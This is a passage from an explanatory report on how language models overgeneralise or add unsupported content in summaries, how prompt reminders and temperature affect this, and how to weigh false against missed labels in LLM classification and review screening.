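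Something similar may have happened in the clinical study. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, produced 29 hallucinations with a plain prompt and 57 after Seethakantha and colleagues trained it on clinicians' instructions for patients leaving hospital.

By 2025, the rates on news articles were much lower. Ravichander and colleagues tested 14 models on 1,278 articles and found that the share of unsupported statements in summaries was 2 percent for GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B, 3 percent for GPT-4, and 70 percent for the worst model, Alpaca 7B. These figures count statements, whereas the 2020 figures count summaries with at least one error. A summary of ten statements, each with an independent 2 percent chance of being wrong, has about an 18 percent chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

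The type of error had also changed. Of 100 unsupported statements the researchers examined from the better models, 83 misrepresented something in the article and only 17 added an outside fact. An instruction not to add information would therefore fail to prevent most of these errors, even if the models followed it perfectly.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested five models released in 2026: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. Four automated methods split each summary into claims and checked them against the source. The table shows the average support scores, where 100 percent would mean that the source supports every claim.

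| Documents | Human summaries | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese web novels | 84.3% | 77.1–78.9% |
| Research papers, summarised for the public | 68.9% | 72.4–75.2% |
| Sets of news articles | 81.6% | 73.7–76.3% |
| Recorded research talks | 79.8% | 72.1–74.8% |
| EU laws in 24 languages | 85.0% | 77.9–80.3% |

By this measure, 20 to 28 percent of the models' content lacked support. Because the documents are harder and the checking methods are different, these figures don't show that summaries have got worse since GPT-4. The human summaries also lost 15 to 31 points, partly because people who write about research for the public add true background that is not in the paper. When the researchers also allowed evidence from the web, the human summaries scored higher than the models' on average.

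People who compared the summaries also rated the human-written ones as more faithful, as did the five models when used as judges. For research papers, the gap in the models' ratings grew from 0.26 points on a five-point scale for the shortest third of the documents to 0.57 for the longest third.

Test makers also change their tests as models improve. Vectara, a company that ranks models by hallucination rate, replaced its dataset with a larger, harder one to challenge models such as GPT-5, so a model's old and new rates can't be compared. None of these rates separates conclusions broader than the source's from other errors.

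### Three prompts and 4,900 summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee measured broadening directly in ten models, four that were widely used at the start of 2024 and six newer ones they tested in March 2025. The models wrote 4,300 summaries of research abstracts and 600 of full articles. The 200 abstracts came from four medical journals, including *The Lancet*, and four general science journals, including *Nature*.

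The simple prompt only asked for a summary. The systematic prompt included the phrase "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", which had improved accuracy in an earlier study of other tasks. The accuracy prompt said "do not introduce any inaccuracies when summarizing".

Two experts then read the results reported in each abstract and summary. They classified a text as generalised if it contained at least one of these:

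- **A generic claim:** a present-tense statement about a whole category with no quantity attached, such as "parental warmth is protective". Generic claims are vague, since "children like sweets" could mean some, most or all children.
- **A present-tense result:** a finding stated as true now instead of as something the researchers observed.
- **A recommendation:** advice to doctors, governments or others, based on the result.

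All other texts counted as restricted. Another researcher classified 100 of the texts without knowing who or what had written them. Agreement between the coders was high (kappa between 0.79 and 0.95). The coders judged only whether a text contained a broad conclusion, not whether the evidence justified it.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 were generalised. When ChatGPT-4o summarised all 100 with the simple prompt, 65 of the summaries were generalised, which is 45 percentage points more. The table shows this difference for the six models that received all three prompts.

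| Model | Simple | Systematic | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 17 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |

The accuracy prompt produced the highest excess for every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which it produced the lowest. Across the whole dataset, it raised the odds of a generalised summary by a factor of 1.90 compared with the simple prompt (95 percent confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26, p = 0.020). The result only just met the significance threshold of 0.025, which the researchers had made stricter because they ran several analyses.

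The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), so an odds ratio of 1.9 does not mean 1.9 times as many summaries. If half the summaries were generalised with the simple prompt, the odds would be 1. Multiplying by 1.9 would raise the odds to 1.9, which is a probability of 1.9 / 2.9, or about 66 percent.

The results behind this average also differ widely between models. With 100 summaries per prompt, the difference between two prompts has a standard error of roughly 4 to 7 points if we treat the two sets as independent samples. DeepSeek's 41-point increase is much larger than we would expect by chance, and ChatGPT-4o's 15-point increase is probably real too. The other changes, including Claude's decrease, are each less than two standard errors. The experiment is therefore good evidence that this instruction backfired in two models, and weaker evidence of a general effect.

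The systematic prompt had no significant effect on average, but DeepSeek's excess rose by 22 points with it. Since that prompt did not mention inaccuracies, DeepSeek's reaction to the accuracy prompt may have come partly from the extra instructions rather than the request for accuracy.

### A measure that mostly counts tense

Generic claims are in the present tense by definition, and recommendations usually are too. A summary therefore counts as generalised if it states even one result in the present tense, and almost always counts as restricted if it states none that way.

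The detailed results for the four older models confirm this. For every model and prompt, the same number of summaries gained a generalised conclusion as changed from past to present tense. For GPT-4 Turbo with the simple prompt, both figures are 41 out of 200. Advice played almost no part, since only 5 of its summaries turned a description into a recommendation and 7 did the reverse.

A change of tense can mislead readers, but it can also be a matter of style. Peters and Chin-Yee count "The results suggest that coffee does not increase early heartbeats" as generalised, although it attributes the claim to a study and includes a hedge. They acknowledge that many of the broader claims were hedged like this, but still count them as errors because the original authors may have chosen narrower wording for lack of evidence. That argument is convincing for the dulaglutide summary, which dropped the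 limits of the trial, but less so for a summary that changed only "did" to "does".

The length of a summary matters too, because one present-tense result is enough. If each result has a probability q of appearing in the present tense, the chance that a summary with n results is generalised is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 0.1, this is 41 percent for five results and 57 percent for eight. The researchers say their prompts asked for "systematic, detailed, and faithful" summaries, and their analysis did not adjust for length. A prompt that led a model to report more results could therefore raise the score even if the model handled each result the same way.

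The choice of abstracts also affected the results. Of all 200 abstracts, 108 were generalised, so 88 of the 100 from journals that cover several sciences must have been. GPT-4 Turbo's summaries of those 100 abstracts were generalised in 91 cases with the simple prompt and 95 with the accuracy prompt. There was little room for an increase because the originals were already broad. The measured problem is mainly that models remove caution from cautious medical writing.

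### Temperature

Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model departs from its most probable next token. If s_t is the score a model gives to token t (the w_t · h of the formula for next-token probabilities), then at temperature T

P(t) = exp(s_t / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

As the temperature approaches 0, the most probable token gets all the probability. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalised summary were 76 percent lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7, and they recommend 0 for important summaries.

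This measure is particularly sensitive to temperature. If a model writes "did" 77 percent of the time and "does" 23 percent of the time at a temperature of 0.7, the chance of at least one "does" in five results is 1 − 0.77⁵, or 73 percent. At temperature 0, the model would always write the more likely word, which in this example is "did". If "does" were more likely, the model would use the broader wording every time.

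A lower temperature helps only with errors that appear in some attempts and not others, and some errors are stable. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, had models answer each prompt several times and used a program to group the answers by meaning. In a set of financial summaries, the program put all the answers in one group for 99 percent of the prompts that led to hallucinations. It may have missed small differences, such as a changed figure, but the result suggests that many of these errors would also occur at temperature 0.

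Temperature made almost no difference to the overall faithfulness of the 2026 models. Liu and colleagues asked people to compare human and model summaries of 120 documents. People judged the human summary more faithful in 68 percent of comparisons when the models ran at temperature 0, and in 69 percent at both 0.3 and 0.7.

### Comparison with summaries for doctors

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared summaries of the same 100 articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and experts who summarise medical research for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely to be generalised than the articles were, but the odds of being generalised were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries as for the experts' (95 percent confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

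The gap was largest for the newer models. The odds ratio was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo through its API, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. A university press office might have done worse than the *Journal Watch* writers, since it has more reason to exaggerate. Still, the comparison shows that people can write a short summary that is no broader than the article without a special reminder.

### Why a request for accuracy might fail

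Peters and Chin-Yee suggest, as an untested idea, that mentioning inaccuracies in the prompt might make them more likely in a model's output. They compare this to being told not to think of a pink elephant, since people who try to suppress a thought often find that it comes to mind more easily. There is some evidence that forbidding a particular word can make a model more likely to use it, but "inaccuracies" does not name any particular wrong claim.

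They also point to training on human preferences, which may reward confident, widely applicable answers over qualified ones. This could explain why models broaden claims at all, but not why they do so more often when asked for accuracy.

Another possibility is that the model does not treat a broad claim as inaccurate. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), language models rated scientific conclusions, including generic ones, higher than laypeople or scientists did. A model that rates "dulaglutide is effective" as fully credible can follow an instruction to avoid inaccuracies and still write that sentence. This explains why the reminder might do nothing, but an increase in broad claims would need a further cause, such as longer summaries.

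Part of the overconfidence may also come from the source text. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in some fields, a model rated a paper's main result as stronger when given the abstract than when given the discussion section. The study covered only one model and one publisher.

Abstracts may also be getting less cautious. *SciZoom* (2026) found that words such as "may" and "suggest" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into use. The timing is consistent with researchers' writing tools removing hedges, but does not prove that they do. A reminder cannot make a model keep a hedge that is missing from its input, so a user who needs the authors' caution should include the discussion section.

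### What other changes to the prompt achieved

The study has not been repeated on the models of late 2026 in any of the work discussed here, but several newer experiments tested other instructions. Jaaouine and King (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, tried seven prompts on eight abstracts about yeast, using six open models. The prompts were:

- a bare request to summarise
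- a fuller instruction to write a concise abstract
- the fuller instruction with a list of required sections
- the bare request with one or two key sentences from the abstract repeated (two prompts)
- the bare request with one or two random sentences repeated (two prompts)

Repeating sentences, whether important or random, made the summaries share more words with the abstract. The researchers treat this overlap as an indirect sign of fewer hallucinations, but it is a poor way to detect broadened claims. "Coffee did not raise the heart rate" and "Coffee does not raise the heart rate" share six of their seven words, though only the second is a general claim. None of the prompts asked for accuracy or told the model to keep the abstract's hedges, so the experiment can't show whether either instruction works.

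Liu and colleagues come closer, because they compared one-sentence requests for a summary with detailed prompts on the 2026 models. The detailed prompts explained the kind of document, listed quality criteria and set an output format. For four of the five types of document, they also included an instruction not to add information that was not in the source. The table shows how often people judged the human summary more faithful, so a lower figure is better for the models.

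| Instructions | Human summary judged more faithful |
|---|---|
| One sentence | 74% |
| Detailed prompt | 68% |
| Detailed prompt, listing the main claims and their evidence first | 65% |
| Detailed prompt, then checking and revising the draft | 64% |

Any harm from the prohibition was too small to cancel the benefits of the rest of the prompt. The prohibition may even have helped, but the detailed prompt changed too many things at once to tell. The differences are also small for a test with 120 documents. Listing claims and their evidence before writing looks promising because it makes the model return to the source for each claim, as asking for a quotation before a label does.

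The clinical study by Seethakantha and colleagues also compares a general request with more specific feedback, although it does not isolate the wording of a prompt. Llama-3.1-8B wrote instructions for patients from an account of their hospital stay. The model then revised its drafts, either by looking for problems itself or with help from a detector that identified unsupported passages. Clinicians counted the errors without knowing which method had produced each text.

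| Method | All errors | Unsupported content | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 29 | 21 | 8 |
| Revision without a detector | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Revision with a concept-matching detector | 25 | 24 | 1 |
| Revision with a detector that checks for listed types of error | 22 | 17 | 5 |

When the model revised its work without a detector, it removed most of the contradictions but added unsupported content. Unsupported medications rose from 1 to 6, and unsupported numbers from 0 to 3. Using a detector to identify doubtful passages worked better, although with counts this small, the difference between 31 and 22 errors could be due to chance. The detector also gave the model information about its particular draft, which a reminder written in advance cannot do.

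### Instructions without a source

Reminding a model to be accurate can't supply facts it wasn't given. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (Renze, 2026) examines a book of 366 daily entries that OpenAI models wrote in the first person about Renze's life. The models received a template, two sample entries and a quotation for each day, but not Renze's memoirs or other records. An AI auditor compared the main scene in each entry with those records and could confirm only 12 of the 366. The records contradicted 19 scenes. The rest were unconfirmed, but not necessarily false.

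Renze then had newer models write 60 of the entries again. Given the original inputs, neither GPT-5.4 nor Claude Sonnet 5 produced a scene that the auditors could confirm. In another version, Renze also gave GPT-5.4 excerpts from the records and told it to use only confirmed material and to say when it did not know. The auditors confirmed 10 of these 60 scenes, a statistically significant improvement (p = 0.0013).

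Renze always used the excerpts and the instruction together, so either or both could have caused the improvement. The excerpts seem the more likely cause, since a model cannot describe a real event without information about it. The instruction alone could still have reduced invention by causing the model to respond that it had no story to tell. Testing this would require one version with only the excerpts and another with only the instruction.

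Even with both, 50 of the 60 entries failed the check. One reason may be that the template asked for a personal anecdote every day, which the model could not supply accurately when the excerpts contained no suitable event. A template that allowed entries without an anecdote might have helped more than a stricter reminder.

### Reminders that name the error

A specific reminder names a feature of the source that the summary must keep, while a general one leaves what counts as inaccurate up to the model. The table gives a possible reminder for each type of drift.

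| Change | Specific reminder |
|---|---|
| Dropped qualifiers | "For each result, state the population studied, the comparison and the length of the study." |
| Lost hedges | "Keep the authors' hedges, such as 'may' and 'was associated with'." |
| Past tense turned into present | "Report results in the past tense." |
| Finding turned into advice | "Include a recommendation only if the authors make it, and attribute it to them." |
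| Added detail | "Include a name, number or test only if it appears in the source." |

With these instructions, the dulaglutide summary could read: "In young people with type 2 diabetes, weekly dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks." This is hardly longer than the misleading version. A shop summarising complaints could ask for the number of customers and the period, so that "Three customers reported late parcels in May" does not become "Parcels arrive late".

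Specific reminders are likely to work better than general ones because the model can follow them without judging how far a result applies, and a person can check each one against the source. In the labelling test on well-known people, a reminder about namesakes eliminated a particular error, while the biology system over-labelled despite a general instruction not to add information. However, neither experiment compared the two kinds of reminder on the same task.

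Models could also follow specific reminders only superficially. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend that developers automatically add an instruction to summarise studies in the past tense, but they did not test it. This would almost certainly improve scores on their measure, which depends heavily on tense. But "Dulaglutide was an effective and safe treatment" would count as restricted, even though it still omits the doses and the 26-week limit and adds the claim about safety. A model could also follow the reminder about hedges by adding "may" to every sentence, which would make strong findings look weak.

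### An experiment to compare the reminders

A fair test would give each model the same documents and change only one sentence of the prompt. The versions could be:

1. no reminder
2. a neutral sentence of about the same length, to measure the effect of a longer prompt
3. a general prohibition, such as "Do not introduce inaccuracies"
4. a general request, such as "Be accurate"
5. specific reminders about population, hedges, tense, advice and added details

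Comparing versions 3 and 4 would show whether mentioning inaccuracies causes the harm. As in the tests proposed for exclusions, each type of reminder needs several wordings, and the tests should include current models with and without reasoning. All versions should set the same length limit. Most of the documents should be cautiously worded, because a source that already makes broad claims leaves little room for a summary to broaden them.

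The coders should not know which prompt produced a summary. For every result, they should record separately whether the summary kept the population, the hedge and the tense, and whether it added advice or details. They should also record any results the summary omitted, since a model could avoid broad claims by reporting almost nothing.

The researchers could test whether the wording affects readers by showing people either the original or a summary and asking which patients the result applies to. A reminder about tense could improve the score by changing the verbs but still leave readers thinking the drug works for everyone.

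One hundred documents would be enough to detect a large effect but not a modest one. If specific reminders corrected 12 of every 100 summaries and spoiled 6, a test would need about 400 documents, by the rule of thumb for comparing two prompts.

Specific reminders would have strong support if they preserved the features they name better than the neutral sentence did and also made readers' understanding more accurate, while the general reminders did neither. If the neutral sentence caused as much broadening as the general prohibition, the cause would be the extra text, not the mention of inaccuracies. The researchers could also test each specific reminder alone, because a model that keeps the population when told to may still drop the hedge.

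## How many correct labels are lost when false ones are suppressed?

An instruction that makes a model assign a label less often can remove correct labels as well as false ones. *When F1 Is Not Enough*, for example, narrowed the "Descriptive" entry, which removed about 12 false labels and 8 correct ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends mainly on how common the label is and how serious each kind of error is.

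### The trade in numbers

Suppose the shop receives 10,000 messages, and 200 of them ask for a refund. The false-positive rate is the share of the other 9,800 messages that get the label. The table compares a lenient prompt with a strict one.

| | Lenient prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 75% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 1% |
| Correct labels | 180 | 150 |
| False labels | 490 | 98 |
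| Missed requests | 20 | 50 |
| Precision | 27% | 60% |
| F1 | 0.41 | 0.67 |

The strict prompt avoids 392 false labels but loses 30 correct ones. It has the better F1, but F1 does not measure the consequences of each error. The lenient prompt finds 30 more customers who are waiting for their money, and if a clerk needs one minute to dismiss each false label, it adds about six and a half hours of work. The lenient prompt is the better choice if missing one request is worse than dealing with about 13 false labels (392 / 30).

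Rare labels make over-labelling look worse. If π is the share of messages that deserve the label, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

With 2,000 refund requests instead of 200, the same lenient prompt would produce 1,800 correct labels and 400 false ones, a precision of 82 percent. The model would be just as likely to mislabel any given message, but there would be more correct labels and fewer other messages to mislabel as refund requests. The strict prompt would then lose 300 correct labels to avoid 320 false ones, a much worse trade-off than with 200 requests.

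*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a model to estimate how often users see content that breaks the site's rules. If 0.1 percent of views involve a violation, a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent makes about half of the detected violations false. The team therefore looks for the prompt with the lowest false-positive rate among those that keep recall above a set minimum.

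*Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025), a simulation of medical labelling, leads to similar advice, which is to prioritize avoiding false positives when a finding is rare and missed cases when it is common. This makes sense for measuring a diagnostic model's performance. It would be bad advice for a rare disease that is dangerous to miss, because a label's frequency determines which error will be more common but not which is more harmful.

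A shop that only wants to know how many customers ask for refunds can correct the total instead of the labels. Dobi and colleagues use a formula from medical testing:

true share = (measured share − f) / (r − f)

The lenient prompt labels 670 messages, or 6.7 percent, so the corrected share is (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.9 − 0.05), which is 2 percent, or 200 requests. But the result is sensitive to the false-positive rate, f. If the shop believed f was 4 percent instead of 5, it would calculate 314 requests. The correction also doesn't show which of the 670 labels are false.

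### Asking for fewer false labels

De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, measured this trade-off on 100 interview excerpts. The models had to find five grammatical features, such as the missing "is" in "she fun". The first prompts, which the researchers edited by hand, produced many false positives. The researchers then told each model about this problem and had it write its own prompts, with precision as the priority.

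| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.99 → 0.98 | 0.84 → 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning | 0.49 → 0.57 | 0.95 → 0.91 | 0.62 → 0.69 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.51 → 0.61 | 0.92 → 0.75 | 0.62 → 0.65 |

Precision rose by 8 to 11 points for all three features, but recall fell by anywhere from 1 to 17 points. The number of correct labels lost for each false one removed is not fixed, and a model that separates the cases well can become stricter while losing very few. Each feature occurred in only 11 to 30 excerpts, so the exact figures are uncertain. The new prompts also changed more than the emphasis on precision, and better definitions may have produced some of the gain.

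Simply telling a model which error is worse seems less reliable. In *Using tournaments to calculate AUROC for zero-shot classification with LLMs*, Yoon, Bulovic and Miller (2025) added a sentence to their prompts saying that false positives had worse consequences than false negatives. On a test of whether sentences are grammatical, this lowered Llama-3.2-3B's precision from 0.87 to 0.76 and also reduced its recall. GPT-4o mini's precision hardly changed. The opposite sentence raised recall on the grammar test but not on a test of medical claims. Both models are small and date from 2024.

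A newer model, GPT-5.2, did respond in *TriggerBench* (2026), which tests whether models remember to act when a particular situation arises. GPT-5.2 intervened too often, and when it was told that false alarms carry a heavy penalty, it became more cautious but its recall fell. GPT-4o intervened too rarely, and when it was told to intervene more, its accuracy on one group of cases that needed no intervention fell by 35 points. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) reports a similar limit in a task about whether one thing directly causes another. Recall was higher than precision in 68 of 72 combinations of model and dataset, and no style of prompt consistently improved the balance.

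### Models that already label too little

Stricter prompts are meant for models that label too much. In *MultiSoc-4D*, Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026) found that four models labelled too little when given Bengali social media comments. The table shows how often each model used four of the labels on 500 comments that people had also labelled.

| Label | People | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini | Grok |
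|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 46 | 26 | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| Sarcastic | 35 | 33 | 12 | 2 | 7 |
| Neutral sentiment | 316 | 173 | 446 | 460 | 470 |
| "Other" topic | 291 | 169 | 427 | 390 | 441 |

On average, the models missed 79.9 percent of the hateful comments and 75.0 percent of the sarcastic ones. They labelled an average of 14 comments as hateful, about 9 of them correctly. That implies a false-positive rate of about 1 percent, the same as with the strict prompt in the shop example, but a recall of only 20 percent, compared with 75 percent in that example. A team that checked only for false labels would think this prompt was working well.

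The guidelines told annotators to choose "Other", "Neutral" or "No" when unsure, and the prompt told the models to prioritise neutral labels where appropriate. Pramanik and colleagues blame these instructions for the missing labels. They may be partly right, but they didn't test the models without the instructions, and the human annotators found far more hateful comments using the same guidelines. Claude used "Neutral" and "Other" much less often than people did, and it labelled 231 comments negative, compared with 90 for people. With the same instructions, three models under-labelled sentiment and one over-labelled it, so another instruction limiting when to use the negative label might help Claude but make the other three worse.

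Agreement between the models did not reveal the problem. The models nearly always agreed that a comment was not sarcastic, but they never unanimously labelled one as sarcastic. Their kappa for sarcasm was about zero, which means their agreement was no better than chance.

*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar difference between two Claude models. The researchers studied conversations in which programmers asked a chatbot for things it could not do, such as opening a web page, and used eight codes to label the types of misunderstanding. In 30 test conversations, at least two of the three human annotators agreed on 23 applications of these codes.

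| Model | Codes missed | Codes added | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 1 | 92% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 5 | 79% | 83% |

An exclusion list would be the wrong remedy for Sonnet, because it could remove only one false code and would put 12 correct ones at risk. It might remove some of Opus's five false codes, but Opus also under-labelled when it read a definition too literally. In the full set of conversations, Opus applied the code for internet access only if the user expressly told the chatbot to visit a link. The researchers also wanted the code to cover links supplied as reference material. Rewording the prompt added the code to 105 conversations and removed it from 14.

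Small models can also have trouble applying more detailed rules. The clarified codebook in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* helped the human coders and the more capable models agree, but Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B agreed with the human coders less than before.

### Screening research papers

Missed labels are especially harmful in a systematic review, which is meant to collect all the research on a question. Reviewers first read titles and abstracts to decide which papers to examine in full. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) describes how they judge each paper against inclusion and exclusion criteria and combine these judgements into one decision.

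If a single exclusion is enough to reject a paper, more relevant papers are wrongly rejected as exclusions are added. Suppose a model applies five exclusion criteria, and each wrongly rejects 3 percent of the relevant papers. If these errors are independent, the model loses 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14 percent, of the relevant papers. A refund request label with five exclusions would lose correct labels in the same way.

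Screening prompts often favour inclusion, because a wrongly rejected paper may never reach the review, while a wrongly included one wastes some reading time. The prompt in *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026), a browser tool, includes the rule "when in doubt, include". *ReviewPilot* (2026) combines this approach with a list of near-miss categories to exclude, each of which must follow from an agreed exclusion criterion or the review's focus. Borderline kinds of work stay off the list, and short "rescue conditions" protect exceptions. A paper without an abstract stays in unless its title clearly rules it out.

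Without such rules, a model may treat missing information as a reason to reject. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) describes a paper on estimating the work a software project will take. The review was about expert judgement, which the paper's title and abstract did not mention. The model excluded the paper, but the human reviewers kept it in case the full text was relevant.

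In *LLM4SCREENLIT*, Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2026) show how an ordinary score can hide the loss of correct labels. They reanalysed several models' decisions on 9,695 papers from a software engineering study, 515 of which were relevant.

| Model | Relevant papers found | False inclusions | Accuracy | Relevant papers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 189 | 213 | 94.4% | 63.3% |
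| GPT-4.1 mini | 289 | 331 | 94.3% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 485 | 1,743 | 81.7% | 5.8% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 505 | 7,598 | 21.5% | 1.9% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest accuracy but missed nearly two thirds of the relevant papers. Rejecting every paper would have scored even higher, at 94.7 percent, because so few were relevant. GPT-4o found 196 more relevant papers than GPT-4.1 mini but made 1,412 more false inclusions, or about seven for each relevant paper gained. Switching from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 nano would add almost 300 false inclusions for each additional relevant paper.

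This was the most striking of the 24 studies in the collection, and the models are now old. The table compares models rather than prompts, but the same calculation works for comparing two prompts.

### A score that weights the errors

Madeyski and colleagues propose a score that makes missed papers count more. It starts from the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures the correlation between the model's decisions and the correct ones. The value is 1 for perfect decisions and about 0 for guessing. The weighted version, WMCC, multiplies the number of relevant papers found (TP) and missed (FN) by a weight w. The false inclusions (FP) and correct rejections (TN) stay as they are:

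WMCC = (wTP × TN − FP × wFN) / √((wTP + FP)(wTP + wFN)(TN + FP)(TN + wFN))

This has the same effect as copying every relevant paper w times before calculating the ordinary MCC. With w = 10, GPT-4o scores 0.724, GPT-4.1 mini 0.604, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.466 and GPT-4.1 nano 0.228. GPT-4.1 mini ranks first on the unweighted MCC. The two measures gave different best models in 12 of the 22 studies where a comparison was possible. The researchers suggest 10 as a default weight, but recommend asking the people who will use the review and testing whether other weights change the ranking.

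WMCC is useful for comparing models across reviews, but it doesn't measure the total harm from errors. Suppose missing a refund request is 12 times as bad as a false label. Counting each false label as one unit of harm, the lenient prompt's errors add up to 490 + 12 × 20 = 730 units and the strict prompt's to 98 + 12 × 50 = 698. The strict prompt does less harm, yet the lenient prompt has the higher WMCC, 0.82 against 0.81. A shop that can estimate how much money each kind of error costs should add up those costs instead of using WMCC.

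In two other software engineering reviews that Madeyski and colleagues reanalysed, ChatGPT-4 wrongly rejected 51 papers at the stricter of two settings, but only 6 still counted as lost evidence after reviewers read the full texts. The harm from a wrong rejection therefore depends on whether later stages would have kept the text.

Misses are also harder to notice than false labels, because nobody normally looks at rejected texts. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) describes 209 records that four screening methods all rejected. A later run with GPT-5.4 kept 13 of them. The researchers reread those 13 and found 2 that should have gone on to a full reading. They did not check the full texts of the other 196, so the number of missed papers is unknown.

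### When experts disagree about the label

All these calculations assume that someone knows the correct label. But the reference labels for the biology passages omitted some concepts that the text supported, and in other cases more than one label is defensible.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* tested this with five political scientists who specialised in the subjects of two earlier studies. For each study, the researchers chose the 10 texts on which 13 language models agreed most and the 10 on which they agreed least. Experts who labelled the same texts agreed with one another 93 percent of the time where the models agreed most and 60 percent where they agreed least. If the two possible labels were equally common, guessing would produce about 50 percent agreement.

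If one expert's labels were used as the reference, another expert would therefore appear wrong on about 40 percent of the disputed texts. A model's measured false positives can likewise include labels that experts disagree about. The test used only 40 texts from the two extremes, so it doesn't show how much of ordinary over-labelling is disputable. Some false positives are still clear errors, such as a refund request label on a thank-you note.

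At Pinterest, experts who review the model's false positives usually find borderline content. Dobi and colleagues still count these as errors because measurement has to follow the written policy. That is reasonable if the policy settles the case, but if it doesn't, a stricter prompt only makes the model choose one side of an open question.

*Observational Equivalence* proposes reporting a range in such cases, counting every ambiguous text as a "no" for the lower limit and as a "yes" for the upper limit. Precision can be reported the same way. Suppose that, of the strict prompt's 248 refund labels, 130 are clearly right, 60 are clearly wrong and 58 are disputable. Precision is then between 52 percent (130 / 248) and 76 percent (188 / 248). A new prompt that moved precision from 60 to 65 percent might only have changed how the model handles disputable messages.

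Looking for disagreement between models is an easy way to find such messages, but agreement does not prove that a label is right, as the Bengali comments showed.

### Choosing a prompt by the cost of its errors

The same label can need different prompts for different purposes. Suppose a clerk reads every message labelled as a refund request. Each false label takes one minute, and each missed request leads to a complaint that takes 30. The lenient prompt is better here, because its 490 false labels and 20 missed requests take 490 + 20 × 30 = 1,090 minutes, while the strict prompt's 98 and 50 take 98 + 50 × 30 = 1,598. If the label instead triggers an automatic payment of 20 euros, and a missed request costs 10 euros to put right, the strict prompt is better. Its errors cost 2,460 euros, compared with 10,000 for the lenient prompt.

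A score for each message gives finer control than a choice between two prompts. *TiAb Review Plugin* has the model output a probability that each paper is relevant, and the user sets the threshold. If missing one request is as bad as adding 13 false labels, the shop should label every message with a probability above 1 / (1 + 13), or about 7 percent. This works only if the probabilities are accurate, and the ones models output often aren't.

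Yoon and colleagues have the model compare two texts at a time and choose the one that fits the label better, instead of stating a probability. A chess rating system turns the results into a ranking, and the user chooses the cut-off. On the medical claims, this raised the F1 of Llama-3.2-3B from 0.50 to 0.67. The gain is probably overstated because the researchers chose the best cut-off on the same data. The method also takes 10 to 20 rounds, each requiring about as much computation as labelling all the texts once.

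Another option is to find candidates with a lenient prompt and check them separately. Suppose a second check keeps 95 percent of the lenient prompt's correct labels and removes 90 percent of its false ones. The shop would have 171 correct labels and 49 false ones, which is more correct labels and fewer false ones than the strict prompt gives. O'Brien and colleagues used several such stages. A permissive first screen with an open model found 2,080 possible codes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reduced them to 1,039, and Opus and human annotators checked the rest. However, no later stage can recover a code that an earlier one removed. The researchers say they don't know how many correct codes they lost, and Sonnet later missed nearly half the codes in the test.

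To compare prompts, the shop needs the number of false labels and missed requests for each. False labels are easy to estimate by reading a sample of the labelled messages, but misses take more work. A random sample of 500 messages would contain only about 10 refund requests, too few to distinguish a recall of 75 percent from one of 90 percent. Sampling the rejected messages has the same problem. If someone reads 600 of the 9,752 messages that the strict prompt rejected and finds no refund requests, the share of requests among all the rejected messages could still be as high as about 3 / 600, or 0.5 percent. That would be 49 missed requests, almost a quarter of the total.

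Dobi and colleagues sample more heavily from content that another program rates as risky, then weight the items to correct for the uneven sampling. The heavier sampling increased the share of violations in their samples by a factor of 6 to 11. The shop could read every rejected message that contains the word "money" and one in ten of the others, counting each request found in that second group as ten.

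The measurements also need repeating, because a prompt that misses few cases with one model may miss many more after an update. Recall differed by at least 10 points between the individual models Pinterest's team tested. Pinterest sends a random sample of each day's labelled items to human reviewers and periodically retests the model on a new set of expert labels.
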